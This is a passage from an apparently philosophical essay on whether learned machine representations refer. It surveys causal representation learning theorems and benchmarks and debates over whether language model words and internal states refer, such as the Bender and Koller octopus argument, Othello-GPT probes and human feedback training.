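Connecting the trained controller to a real greenhouse would be like shipping the coin detector to Panama. Its z1 would immediately begin to follow a real heater. If the engineer chose it for that job, Dennett would count its first correct reading as a success, though the engineer would have done the selecting. If somebody plugged it in by mistake, z1 would have no function in the new greenhouse until feedback from the real thermometer gave it one.

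## Learning causal variables from raw data (2019–2026)

Most of the greenhouse controllers so far had a current meter or a thermometer, and whoever installed those sensors had already decided which variables mattered. Causal modelling usually starts with such a choice. An economist, for example, chooses to measure wages and prices, and then asks which affects which. A controller with only a camera pointed at the whole greenhouse has to work out what the variables are as well as how they affect one another, because a picture may contain a million pixels, none of which is the heater or the temperature.

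Researchers call this problem causal representation learning. The variables are latent, meaning the learner has to infer them from data such as pixels. Most of the theory concerns whether these variables are identifiable, that is, whether the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possible model, up to an ambiguity that we can describe exactly.

### The problem in symbols

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, describe a world with n hidden variables, V₁ to Vₙ. The value of each depends on its direct causes and on some independent noise, Uᵢ. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph G, which has no loops. The learner never sees the variables. It sees only the picture X:

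X = f(V)

The mixing function f covers everything that happens between the greenhouse and the picture, including the light, the lens and the sensor. It must be smooth and invertible, so that two different states of the greenhouse never produce the same picture. The learner must recover the graph G and the inverse f⁻¹, which turns a picture back into variables.

For the greenhouse, let H and L be the power of the heater and the lamp, in kilowatts above or below their usual settings. Let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius:

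T = 20 + 5H + 2L + U

U stands for the weather and everything else. H, L and U are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The graph has arrows from H to T and from L to T. The temperature must also be visible in the picture, perhaps in how far the leaves droop.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the camera records the greenhouse for years and nobody interferes. A learner could store H, L and U instead of H, L and T. It can calculate the temperature from these three numbers, so it can reproduce every picture with the right frequency. But H, L and U are independent of one another, so this model has no arrows. It fits the recordings perfectly but implies that turning up the heater changes no other variable.

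The learner might not find H and L. Because they are independent and follow the same bell curve, (H + L)/√2 and (H − L)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A model that stored these two mixtures would match the recordings just as well, but neither of its coordinates would be the heater. Other distributions require more complicated mixtures, but some mixture always works. As Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) recount in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that recordings from a single setting can't identify hidden variables, even if we know they are independent.

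### What interventions add

Now suppose the learner has several sets of pictures, each taken under a different intervention. The camera and all the other causal mechanisms stay the same.

Researchers call an intervention perfect if, like the jammed relay, it cuts a variable off from its causes completely. For example, a powerful air conditioner might hold the greenhouse at temperatures drawn at random, whatever the heater and the lamp are doing, which makes T independent of H and L. The model without arrows stores T − 20 − 5H − 2L as its third coordinate instead of T, and this quantity now depends on both the heater and the lamp. Under that model, the intervention would have created a dependence. A perfect intervention can only remove dependences, so the new pictures rule the model out.

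Opening a window would not have ruled out the model without arrows. If the draught lowers the temperature by three degrees regardless of the heater, that model can represent the drop as a change in U. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume perfect interventions because weaker ones can fail to rule out such false models.

Two different interventions on the same variable are especially useful. Suppose that H averages 1 in one set of pictures and 2 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Take any picture and ask how many times more likely it is in the second set than in the first. Whatever the two sets share cancels out of the answer, including the lamp, the weather and the camera. What remains is

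ratio = e^(H − 1.5)

A picture taken with the heater's power, H, at 1.5 is equally likely in both sets, and one taken with H at 2.5 is about 2.7 times as likely in the second, whether the lamp is bright or dim. This ratio always rises with H, so it measures H on a different scale. The learner can estimate the ratio by training to guess which set a picture came from, without being told about the heater. Any other model that fits both sets must produce the same ratio through a change in one of its coordinates, so that coordinate must be a function of H alone.

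This is the central step in the proof for larger systems. The result for two variables needs less data but an extra condition:

| | Two hidden variables | Any known number of hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| Data required | One set without interventions, and one perfect intervention on each variable | Two different perfect interventions on each variable |
| What the learner knows | Which set has no intervention | Which sets form a pair |
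| What the learner need not know | Which variable each intervention affects | Which variable each pair affects |
| Extra condition | The ordinary and altered mechanisms must not happen to be finely tuned to each other | None of this kind |

The greenhouse has three variables, so it needs six sets of pictures in three known pairs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that one intervention per variable would be enough here too, but have not proved it. Three variables already allow five wrong ways to match the interventions to their targets, and a proof would have to exclude them all.

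### What the theorem leaves open

If the assumptions hold, every model that fits the data matches the true one, except that its coordinates may come in any order that preserves the causal arrows, and each coordinate may be any smooth, invertible function of the true variable it represents.

The learner might therefore store c = 5 − 0.2T instead of the temperature T. This makes c equal to 2 at 15 degrees, 0 at 25 and −1 at 30. An extra kilowatt of heating, which raises the temperature by 5 degrees, lowers c by 1. The model still predicts every picture correctly. No further intervention could show that c is wrong, because for each intervention on the true variables, an equally simple intervention on the rescaled variables produces the same pictures.

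The heater and the lamp may also exchange places, as they could when they had equal probabilities and effects, but the temperature can't exchange places with either, because both arrows point to it. An observer can sometimes tell the heater from the lamp by comparing their arrows' strengths. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure an arrow's strength by how much the joint distribution changes if we cut the arrow and replace the real cause's value with a random one when determining the effect. In the greenhouse, the heater's arrow has a strength of about 2.35 bits and the lamp's about 1.16 bits, and rescaling changes neither number.

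Other calculations do depend on the scale. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat a learned coordinate as a measurement of a hidden variable. They warn that we generally can't calculate the average effect of one variable on another if the scale is unknown. For example, the greenhouse might be at 10 degrees on half of all days and 30 on the other half without a fan, but always at 21 with one. The fan then raises the average temperature from 20 to 21. But if the learned coordinate is the square of the temperature, its average falls from 500 to 441, and anyone who had only the coordinate would wrongly conclude that the fan lowers the average temperature.

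### When nobody can cut the arrows

Jin and Syrgkanis object that it is unclear how anybody could intervene on exactly one variable before the variables are known, and that it may be impossible to cut a variable off from its causes. Few greenhouses, for example, have an air conditioner that can override everything else that affects the temperature. Jin and Syrgkanis study soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes but leave the arrows in the causal graph in place. Insulating the glass might be one, if each kilowatt from the heater then warmed the air by 6 degrees instead of 5.

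With only soft interventions, the learner could replace the temperature T with a mixture such as w = T + 3H. Before the insulation, w = 20 + 8H + 2L + U, and afterwards w = 20 + 9H + 2L + U. The arrows are the same as for T, and every soft intervention on T is also a soft intervention on w. To predict how far the leaves will droop, the learner can recover the true temperature by subtracting 3H from w. Only a perfect intervention would reveal the substitution. If the air conditioner held T steady regardless of the heater, w would still rise by 3 with every extra kilowatt.

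In general, a variable can become mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. The temperature affects nothing in this model, so it can become mixed with both of its causes, the heater and the lamp. The heater and the lamp have no causes in the model, so each is recovered unmixed.

Adding a plant to the model can help. If the plant's growth depended only on temperature, the heater and the lamp wouldn't affect growth directly, so the learner could recover the temperature up to rescaling. But plants also need light. If the lamp affects growth directly, the temperature can still become mixed with the lamp, though no longer with the heater. The plant's growth, now the last variable in the chain, would have the same problem.

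Jin and Syrgkanis prove that additional soft interventions can't remove this ambiguity. In simulations of simple linear systems with five to ten variables, their algorithm recovered about 80% of the models, up to these mixtures.

### Is a missing name a missing referent?

The first coordinate can refer to a particular device even though training could have matched it to either the heater or the lamp. In any one trained model, the encoder, which turns pictures into coordinates, makes the first number follow one of the two devices. We can find out which by turning up the heater and seeing which number moves. Training the model again from a different random start might swap the order, but each coordinate would still follow one particular device. An unknown scale doesn't remove the referent either, just as a thermometer with no numbers printed on it still follows the temperature.

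To read the model, the gardener now needs a scale for each coordinate as well as the three labels. If she knows that c is a straight-line function of temperature, two thermometer readings will fix its scale. If the function could be any curve, she needs many more. Either way, she would be discovering what c already measures.

Even the mixture w has something to refer to, because it accurately tracks the temperature plus three times the heater's power, a quantity that has no name. A philosopher who agreed with Lewis that natural properties are more eligible referents might argue that w really refers to temperature, but nothing in the pictures would support that reading.

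But the theorem assumes from the start that the pictures came from a heater, a lamp and a temperature through f, so it doesn't establish what the coordinates refer to. A camera at the pumping station that happened to produce the same pixels would lead to the same coordinates, so defenders of structure can't cite the theorem as proof that structure is enough. The theorem also relies on the ordinary meanings of "cause" and "intervention", which Putnam's permutations would call into question.

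The theorem also doesn't determine which link in the causal chain a coordinate refers to. It requires the mixing function to be the same in every set of pictures, which excludes the case of the leaf over the lens. In the data it allows, a heater at a certain power and the image of that heater always occur together. To say that the coordinate refers to the heater and not to the pattern of pixels, we still need something like Dretske's extra sensors or an account of what the coordinate is for.

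A more basic question is what makes H, L and T the *true* variables. For von Kügelgen and colleagues, causal variables are the ones on which interventions are defined. Suppose the control panel had only two dials, one that changes the total power of the heater and lamp, and another that shifts power from the lamp to the heater without changing the total. A learner that intervened with these dials would arrive at "total" and "balance" as its variables, because each dial changes both the heater and the lamp. Arrows from these variables to the temperature would still be correct, since the temperature depends on both.

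The electrician who built the panel may never have labelled anything or seen the controller, but her choice of dials determined what the controller's coordinates would correspond to. She influenced what the coordinates refer to without interpreting them. The learner needs changes that affect only a few things at a time, but people don't have to arrange them. A passing cloud dims the sunlight without affecting the heater, and an animal's muscles let it change some things and not others.

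### What the designers still supply

In practice, people do arrange it, and they supply a good deal besides:

| What the theorem assumes | What this means for the greenhouse |
|---|---|
| The number of hidden variables is known | Somebody tells the learner to look for three |
| Every variable is continuous | A heater that is only ever on or off doesn't qualify |
| The causal graph has no loops | A thermostat that turns down the heater on warm days doesn't qualify |
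| The noise terms are independent | If frost affects both the heater setting and the temperature, it must count as another variable |
| The mixing function is smooth, invertible and always the same | Nobody may move the camera, and no two states may look alike |
| Each perfect intervention affects one variable | Something must be able to set the temperature regardless of the heater |

None of this specifies what a coordinate stands for, so nearly all of it counts as "without human help" on the loose reading. The least clear case is knowing which sets of pictures form a pair, because "these two sets concern the same thing" is a kind of label, even if it doesn't identify the thing. A controller that carried out its own interventions could find the pairs itself by recording when it had sent different commands to the same relay. This would work for its experiments on the heater and on the lamp,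 but for the temperature it would need an actuator strong enough to override both the heater and the lamp.

The learner fails on the strict reading because someone tells it how many variables to find. If Taddeo and Floridi count the axes of a robot's graph as meaning supplied from outside, they would surely object to supplying that number too.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) deals with variables that can only be 0 or 1. The researchers generated 10,000 simple images of balls, in which two hidden variables affect a third, which affects a fourth, and their method recovered this graph exactly. To find out what each learned variable stood for, they switched the variables on one at a time and checked which pixels became more likely to show a ball. This answers the observer's question in the same way as turning up the heater,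 though the researchers knew what to expect because they had designed the scene.

### The light tunnel

The theorems also assume unlimited data and a learner that always finds the best-fitting model. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested what happens when these assumptions don't hold. They used a light tunnel, a long box with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two polarizing filters in between. The filters block more or less light depending on the angle between them. Five inputs control the system: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters. Other sensors measure the light at several points, the current the light source draws and the filters' angles.

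The researchers set the five inputs themselves, so they knew the correct values. To check that the pictures contained enough information to recover these values, they trained a network on pictures paired with the correct inputs. It could reliably recover all five from new pictures.

They then tried three existing methods, published between 2022 and 2024, that must find the variables without being given their values. The methods rely on different kinds of evidence.

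The first method compares pictures taken under different interventions, much as in the greenhouse. It received 60,000 pictures, 10,000 from each of six settings. Gamella and colleagues paired the learned variables with the true ones and averaged the strength of the correlations. The method scored 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. They also counted the wrong arrows in its causal graph and found an average of 7.6. In five runs from different random starts, it produced five very different graphs.

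Gamella and colleagues then replaced the tunnel with a simulator that calculated a similar picture from the same five inputs, without noise. The same method now scored 0.891, with two wrong arrows, so noise in the real tunnel seems to have caused the earlier failure. The light source flickers about 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filters change how much both matter. The method assumes that X is an exact function of V. Breaking that assumption harms its results, and no real camera satisfies it.

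The second method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the three colours by comparing the pictures with readings of light and current, but it failed to recover the angles by comparing the pictures with the angle sensors, although each sensor reports its angle almost exactly. The part of the method that processes pictures had not picked up the angles. A network with the same architecture could do so when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, so the pictures contained the necessary information and this type of network could extract it.

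The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences of pictures and receives the most help. At every step, it gets a label for which of the five inputs somebody has changed. That goes beyond the loose reading, because the labels nearly identify which variable is which. CITRIS still failed on both the real and the simulated data, scoring 0.092 and 0.120 respectively for matching each learned variable to its own input, where 1 would be perfect. In earlier work, its developers had also used the true values to choose the best version of the trained model. Gamella and colleagues considered this step unrealistic and left it out.

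These results don't refute any theorem. Gamella and colleagues can't rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped the second and third methods. After discussions with Locatello and his colleagues, they corrected a statement about one of their scores and clarified how far the tunnel meets the requirement that different inputs produce different pictures. Because they chose the causal relations among the inputs, the experiment tests assumptions about the camera, not about how causes work in nature. That makes the failures more worrying for anyone who hopes to use these methods in a greenhouse, where nobody would have picked the causal formula to suit the method.

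### The position in 2026

Later tests on simulated data suggest that separating the variables is harder than extracting information about them. *CausalVerse* (2025) introduces a collection of realistic simulated scenes, such as a ball on a slope and light bending through a material, and tests existing methods on three of them without ensuring that each method's assumptions hold. On the correlation score used for the first method in the light tunnel, every method averaged below 0.6. One method averaged 0.43 even though its coordinates taken together contained about 97% of the variation in the true variables, because it had not sorted that information into one coordinate per variable. That method was designed only to separate groups of variables.

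A controller could use such a representation to keep the plants warm if some combination of the coordinates gives the temperature, even though no single symbol stands for it. On Shea's account, that combination might still represent the temperature, provided the controller's processing uses it. But there would be no individual variable, such as z3, whose reference we could ask about.

Theory is still ahead of practice. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, observe that the field has concentrated on identifiability and paid much less attention to which tasks to train the learner on, such as reconstructing a picture or filling in a missing part. In their experiments on the *CausalVerse* scenes, whether causal assumptions helped depended strongly on the training task. Designers must therefore also choose the task, with little guidance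 from the theorems.

In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) study how to estimate hidden variables from a limited number of noisy measurements. Their method recovered the variables more accurately than the alternatives on synthetic data and on partly synthetic data about proteins in cells. They assumed that the measurements are weighted sums of the hidden variables, and that the learner already knows the causal graph and which variable each intervention affects. A greenhouse controller that already knew this much would have little left to learn about its variables except their values.

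*CIDER-FM* (2026) tests a system that predicts the effects of interventions. In one task, the system predicts how the light tunnel's red light affects a particular light sensor. But it receives the red, green and blue settings as separate variables, so it doesn't have to find them in a picture. It remains unclear whether any current method could recover all five inputs from the tunnel's real pictures without the labels that made this easy for an ordinary network.

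## Models trained on human text and game records (2020–2026)

Unlike the learners in the light tunnel, which had pictures but no words, early large language models were trained on text alone. In the first stage of its training, a language model receives part of a text, predicts the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. It may never process a picture of a heater, but its training text contains the word "heater" in many sentences written by people who owned one.

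In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that this kind of training could not teach a system what words mean. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to occur together. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its replies might seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. The octopus is in much the same position as Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary, and Bender and Koller thought language models were too.

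Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail some questions about things it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the islanders might never notice the switch. The argument then involves no prediction about the octopus's behaviour and relies on the intuition that its signals would mean nothing without an islander to interpret them, however good its answers were.

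### Colours, places and Othello boards

The activity in one layer of a language model at any moment is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "king" and adding the point for "woman" gave roughly the point for "queen". That might only be a fact about words, so later researchers compared such points with things that aren't words.

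In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activity with CIELAB, a system that assigns three coordinates to each colour. Similar colours tended to produce similar activity, although none of the models had processed an image. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the match as modest but statistically significant on both methods Abdou's team used.

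In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of places and dates inside the language models Llama 2 and Pythia. They trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, to predict where a landmark was or when an event happened. Along certain directions in the models' activity, events appeared in chronological order, and places showed a similar spatial order.

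Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps, so a disc may change colour many times. The network learned from game records that listed moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Yet the researchers could read the board position from the network's activity.

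Researchers first tested whether a network trained on Othello games represented each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes could recover this information well, but linear probes did so poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, which a linear probe could recover easily.

To explain the difference arithmetically, let m be 1 if the disc on a given square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

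| Player about to move | Owner of the disc | m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | That player | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | The opponent | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | That player | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | The opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe for colour computes a sum, am + bt + c, that must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The sums for the two black rows add up to 2c, so c must be positive, but those for the two white rows also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, even though m and t together determine the colour.

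Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's activity so that it represented a disc as "mine" instead of "yours". Its predictions changed to match the altered board, which shows that the network was using this information and not just storing it.

Black and white were sensible labels to try first, since people describe Othello positions that way. But nobody had given the network those labels, and it turned out to use different categories, which the researchers called "mine" and "yours". An observer who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple model of the board. If an observer's labels created the meaning of the network's states, it would be hard to explain why black and white fit worse. The word "mine" is still the researchers' own, and the network has no notion of ownership.

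It is less clear that m refers to anything outside the game record. Coelho Mollo and Millière count the board as something beyond language, because whether m is right depends on the state of the game, not on which moves usually follow which. But the list of moves and the rules determine the position even if nobody ever played the game on a real board, so we could say that m refers to a property of the list. A gardener's diary, by contrast, doesn't determine what it describes. If she writes "heater on" after the heating element has failed, the diary may contain no sign that the heater was cold.

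### Names that people pass on

Another reply to the octopus argument doesn't depend on what is inside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except one sentence he has read, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Gödel proved this, so the sentence is false. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, although Luke couldn't tell the two men apart. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

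Luke differs from the ants because a chain of speakers connects his word to Peano, as in Kripke's account of names. Suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces the same false claim. Its training text was more than a string of letters, because people had already used the name to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to him, even if the model has no access to the history.

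The history of a text can affect what its words refer to, even when the text doesn't reveal that history. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets might have written exactly the same things about "water", but only the people on Earth were writing about H2O. If engineers trained one model on each planet's texts, the two models could be as alike as the controllers in the greenhouse and the pumping station. On Putnam's view, the word "water" would still refer to a different liquid in each model.

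Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. A speaker may also need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Ants don't have such an intention, but small children apparently do, even though they can't explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models could have one. The philosopher Mallory thinks that models can't, and that treating a chatbot's output as meaningful is a useful fiction.

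Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a language model doesn't need to intend to use a name as others do. Kripke required this intention because people sometimes put a name to a new use. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. Koch says that excluding such cases only requires something that ensures continuity between other people's earlier uses of a name and the newcomer's later ones. People usually ensure it by intending, when they first pick up a name, to use it as others do. Afterwards they use the name more or less automatically, and it keeps its referent unless they decide to change it. A language model's training ensures continuity without this intention by making the model use words as the writers of its training text did. Koch concludes that the names in its output can refer even if it has no mental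 states.

In 2025, *Computational Linguistics* published Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism*, an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen's earlier article in the same journal. Ostertag argues that a word's history isn't enough to explain why it refers to one thing and not another. Such an explanation must identify something that makes the difference. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so if John gets it and José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not XYZ because only H2O played a part in the word's history. But history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to *oxygen*, because every sample of water also contains oxygen, so both played a part in the word's history.

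An appeal to chemists might help, since they use "water" for pure samples of H2O but not of oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists' own use of the word varies. A chemist who asks for more water for a warm bath will accept a liquid that would ruin an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to avoid. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can intend to preserve reference, or if reference doesn't require deferring to others, but he doubts that either condition holds.

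The oxygen question is a serious problem for any account of how a word *first* gets its referent, much like the question of whether z1 refers to the heater, the current or the pixels. It seems less serious for someone who learns the word later, because earlier speakers have somehow settled that "water" doesn't mean oxygen, and the newcomer only has to preserve the word's referent. The important question for language models is therefore whether, as Koch believes, something other than an intention can preserve it.

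The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that training breaks the chain. It compares ChatGPT's training to a researcher counting how often "and" appears in philosophy books, who can ignore what the philosophers meant. Training, it argues, likewise treats people's posts as data about which words follow which. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of its training, which is weak evidence because the program was repeating public descriptions, not examining itself. The comparison with counting is also inconclusive, because a child who hears a new name could be described as receiving data about sounds, but still picks up the name.

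According to the essay, the names ChatGPT uses do refer, but for another reason: its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but it can display a true statement about the temperature because its makers designed it to. A bank's computer can send a message addressed to "Samuel" in which the name refers to a father and not to his son of the same name, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either man.

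If designers' intentions fully explain what a model's symbols mean, that meaning is as derived as that of Dennett's coin detector. Those intentions also seem too general to explain particular referents. The people who built ChatGPT may have wanted it to give true answers, but few of them could have had any intention about Peano. Whatever makes the model's "Peano" refer to Peano instead of Gödel must come from the text or from how the model was trained on it. The earlier example of the engineer who believed her thermometer was in a fish pond also showed that a designer's beliefs need not match what a learned symbol tracks.

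### What borrowed reference leaves open

Even if Koch is right, borrowed reference still gets its grounding from people. People named Peano and wrote the sentences about him, and training on text that people wrote counts as human help under both readings of "without human help". A language model that refers in this way is therefore not evidence that a machine could refer without people.

However, meaning borrowed from other people isn't necessarily derived, in the sense of depending on an interpreter. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts refer to it without anyone interpreting them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models are in a similar position, because human writing connects them to things they have never encountered.

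Floridi and colleagues would object that a language model, which has no direct experience of the world, avoids the grounding problem without solving it. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that tests how much direct experience matters. Izzy spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that his words refer. But Izzy has a human brain, with everything evolution built into it, so our confidence about him may not carry over to a network that starts with random connections.

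Borrowing also doesn't settle whether a system could *learn* what its symbols refer to, which Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge was Bender and Koller's main concern. Luke refers to Peano without knowing who Peano was, and a model could likewise refer to coconuts even if it could identify one no better than the octopus could.

Borrowing reference from human speakers also doesn't explain symbols that never had a human name. No chain of speakers connects Othello-GPT's m to a disc or the greenhouse controller's z1 to a heater, so if those states refer, something else must explain it.

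### How training could supply a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that internal states can refer if they carry information about the world and learning selected them for doing so. Even a model trained only on text can get this information fairly easily, because what people write depends partly on how the world is. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for related things tend to occur near each other. A state that tracks such patterns can therefore carry information about the things people were describing.

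It is harder to show that learning selected a state for carrying such information, because training on text rewards only correct predictions of the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can help with prediction by serving a further function, much as a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood. They argue that prediction alone may sometimes produce such functions, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations.

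For example, the heater, the lamp and the temperature give the greenhouse eight possible states. Suppose people could describe each state in 500 ways. A model could learn separately what tends to follow each of the 4,000 descriptions, or it could learn to recognise the eight states and predict what tends to follow each one. The second option takes much less capacity, so training should favour internal variables that track the heater, the lamp and the temperature. Mathematically, the model that predicts text best can also compress it most. The most compact way to store text about an orderly world is often to store the causes that produced it, which is another reason to expect training to favour such variables.

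Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas. Othello has fixed pieces, strict rules and a clear difference between legal and illegal moves, while most writing has none of these. The argument from economy also has a gap, because a variable that meant "the text describes the heater as on" would save as much capacity as one that meant "the heater is on". The two variables would differ only when somebody writes something false, and then the first would better predict what the writer will say next.

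Adding pictures wouldn't necessarily close this gap. CLIP, a system that learned to match photographs with their captions, developed similar internal states for the word "dog" and a picture of a dog. This connects the two states to each other, but CLIP's training rewarded only correct matches, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the states acquired the function of tracking dogs. They conclude that neither cameras nor robot bodies are necessary or sufficient for reference.

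### Warsaw or Kraków?

Williams examines the rival explanation that a model's states mirror patterns in text that happen to resemble patterns in the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in different contexts partly because the colours look different. A network that captured only how people use such words would therefore end up with something like a map of the colours, even if it made no use of the match between the map and the colours.

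Williams relies on Shea's conditions to exclude this rival. They require that the relation between internal states affect what the model does, and that this relation's match with the world explain the model's success.

An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on whether such relations affect a model's answers. They gave language models the example that the capital of France is Paris, then asked for the capital of Poland. The models reached "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activity in certain layers. Without it, they would have answered "Poland".

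In a made-up example with two dimensions, the activity for Poland is (5, 2), and the model adds (1, 3) to get (6, 5), which leads to the output "Warsaw". If the vector (1, 3) represents "capital of", adding it to the activity for China, say (2, 7), should give the activity for Beijing, (3, 10). The researchers tested this by adding the vector from the question about Poland when a model was about to output the name of another country. In successful cases, the output changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

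The intervention often failed to change the answer, although in many of those cases it moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible answers. In 37% of cases it had no effect. The failure rate was lower for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Williams regards this as suggestive evidence that some language models use relations between vectors, and thinks researchers will have to check each proposed relation separately.

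The result doesn't show what the relation stands for. It might be the relation between countries and their capitals, or between words that people often write together. Williams separates the two by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. Without retraining, a model would still answer "Warsaw". That answer would be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

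According to Williams, a model's task depends on what stabilised its behaviour in the past. When a model learns only by predicting text, training adjusts its connections based on the difference between the predicted word and the actual one. If the most likely continuation of a sentence were false, training would not discourage it, so the model's task is to predict text.

Such a model might still use real geography to make its predictions. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first retrieve the true capital and then choose a plausible mistake. Othello-GPT had to predict only moves, but it kept track of the discs to do so.

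Williams suggests an experiment to find out which structure a model relies on, using cases where geography and word patterns disagree. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people probably mention Australia more often with Sydney, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust the model's activity to fit the true capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the more common word pairs, and compare how much each adjustment improves the model's performance. For a model trained only on text, an improvement would mean predicting the text better, whether or not the text is true.

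A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues came close to this. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activity of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they pushed the activity away from the correct location, the models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Pushing it towards the correct location helped a little. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the encoded location affected the answers. But the researchers didn't test a rival structure based on word patterns. They also judged answers by whether they were true, although Williams thinks the right standard for these two models was how probable the answer was as text.

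### What human feedback adds

Most chatbots go through further training in which people judge their answers. In one common method, reviewers choose the better of two answers to the same question. They may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as a reward for the language model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model a new kind of task, and so does Williams. If reviewers reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because it is false, its falsehood helps explain why the model becomes less likely to produce it. An internal state that helps the model choose "Canberra" can then acquire the function of tracking the actual capital. In the earlier stage, truth mattered only as far as it affected what people wrote, so "Sydney" would have been a failure only by accident.

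The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor procedure could be what makes a model's states refer, since earlier training supplies most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive abilities and reference are separate matters. Simple animals have states that refer, and a system could do remarkable things without any such states. Suppose one model goes through both stages of training, and another goes through only the first but, by sheer coincidence, ends up with identical connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the even odder consequence that any state that owes its function to human feedback would refer in the first model but not in the second. Anyone who rejected teleosemantics because of Swampman will reject this too, since it is the same problem.

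In practice, reviewers can reward only what they believe to be true. If Poland moved its capital, reviewers who hadn't heard the news would still choose "Warsaw". Feedback therefore arguably selects for agreement with reviewers rather than for truth. A defender could compare reviewers to the frog, which evolved to snap at small, dark things because they were usually food. Reviewers similarly respond to their beliefs, but if they look up the capital before choosing, facts can explain why they favour an answer. Facts explain much less if reviewers prefer whatever sounds confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where the feedback emphasised factual accuracy.

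Human feedback is also hard to classify under the looser reading of "without human help", which permits rewards but forbids labels. A reviewer who prefers "The heater is on" to "The heater is off" rewards the model but also comes very close to labelling the first sentence as true.

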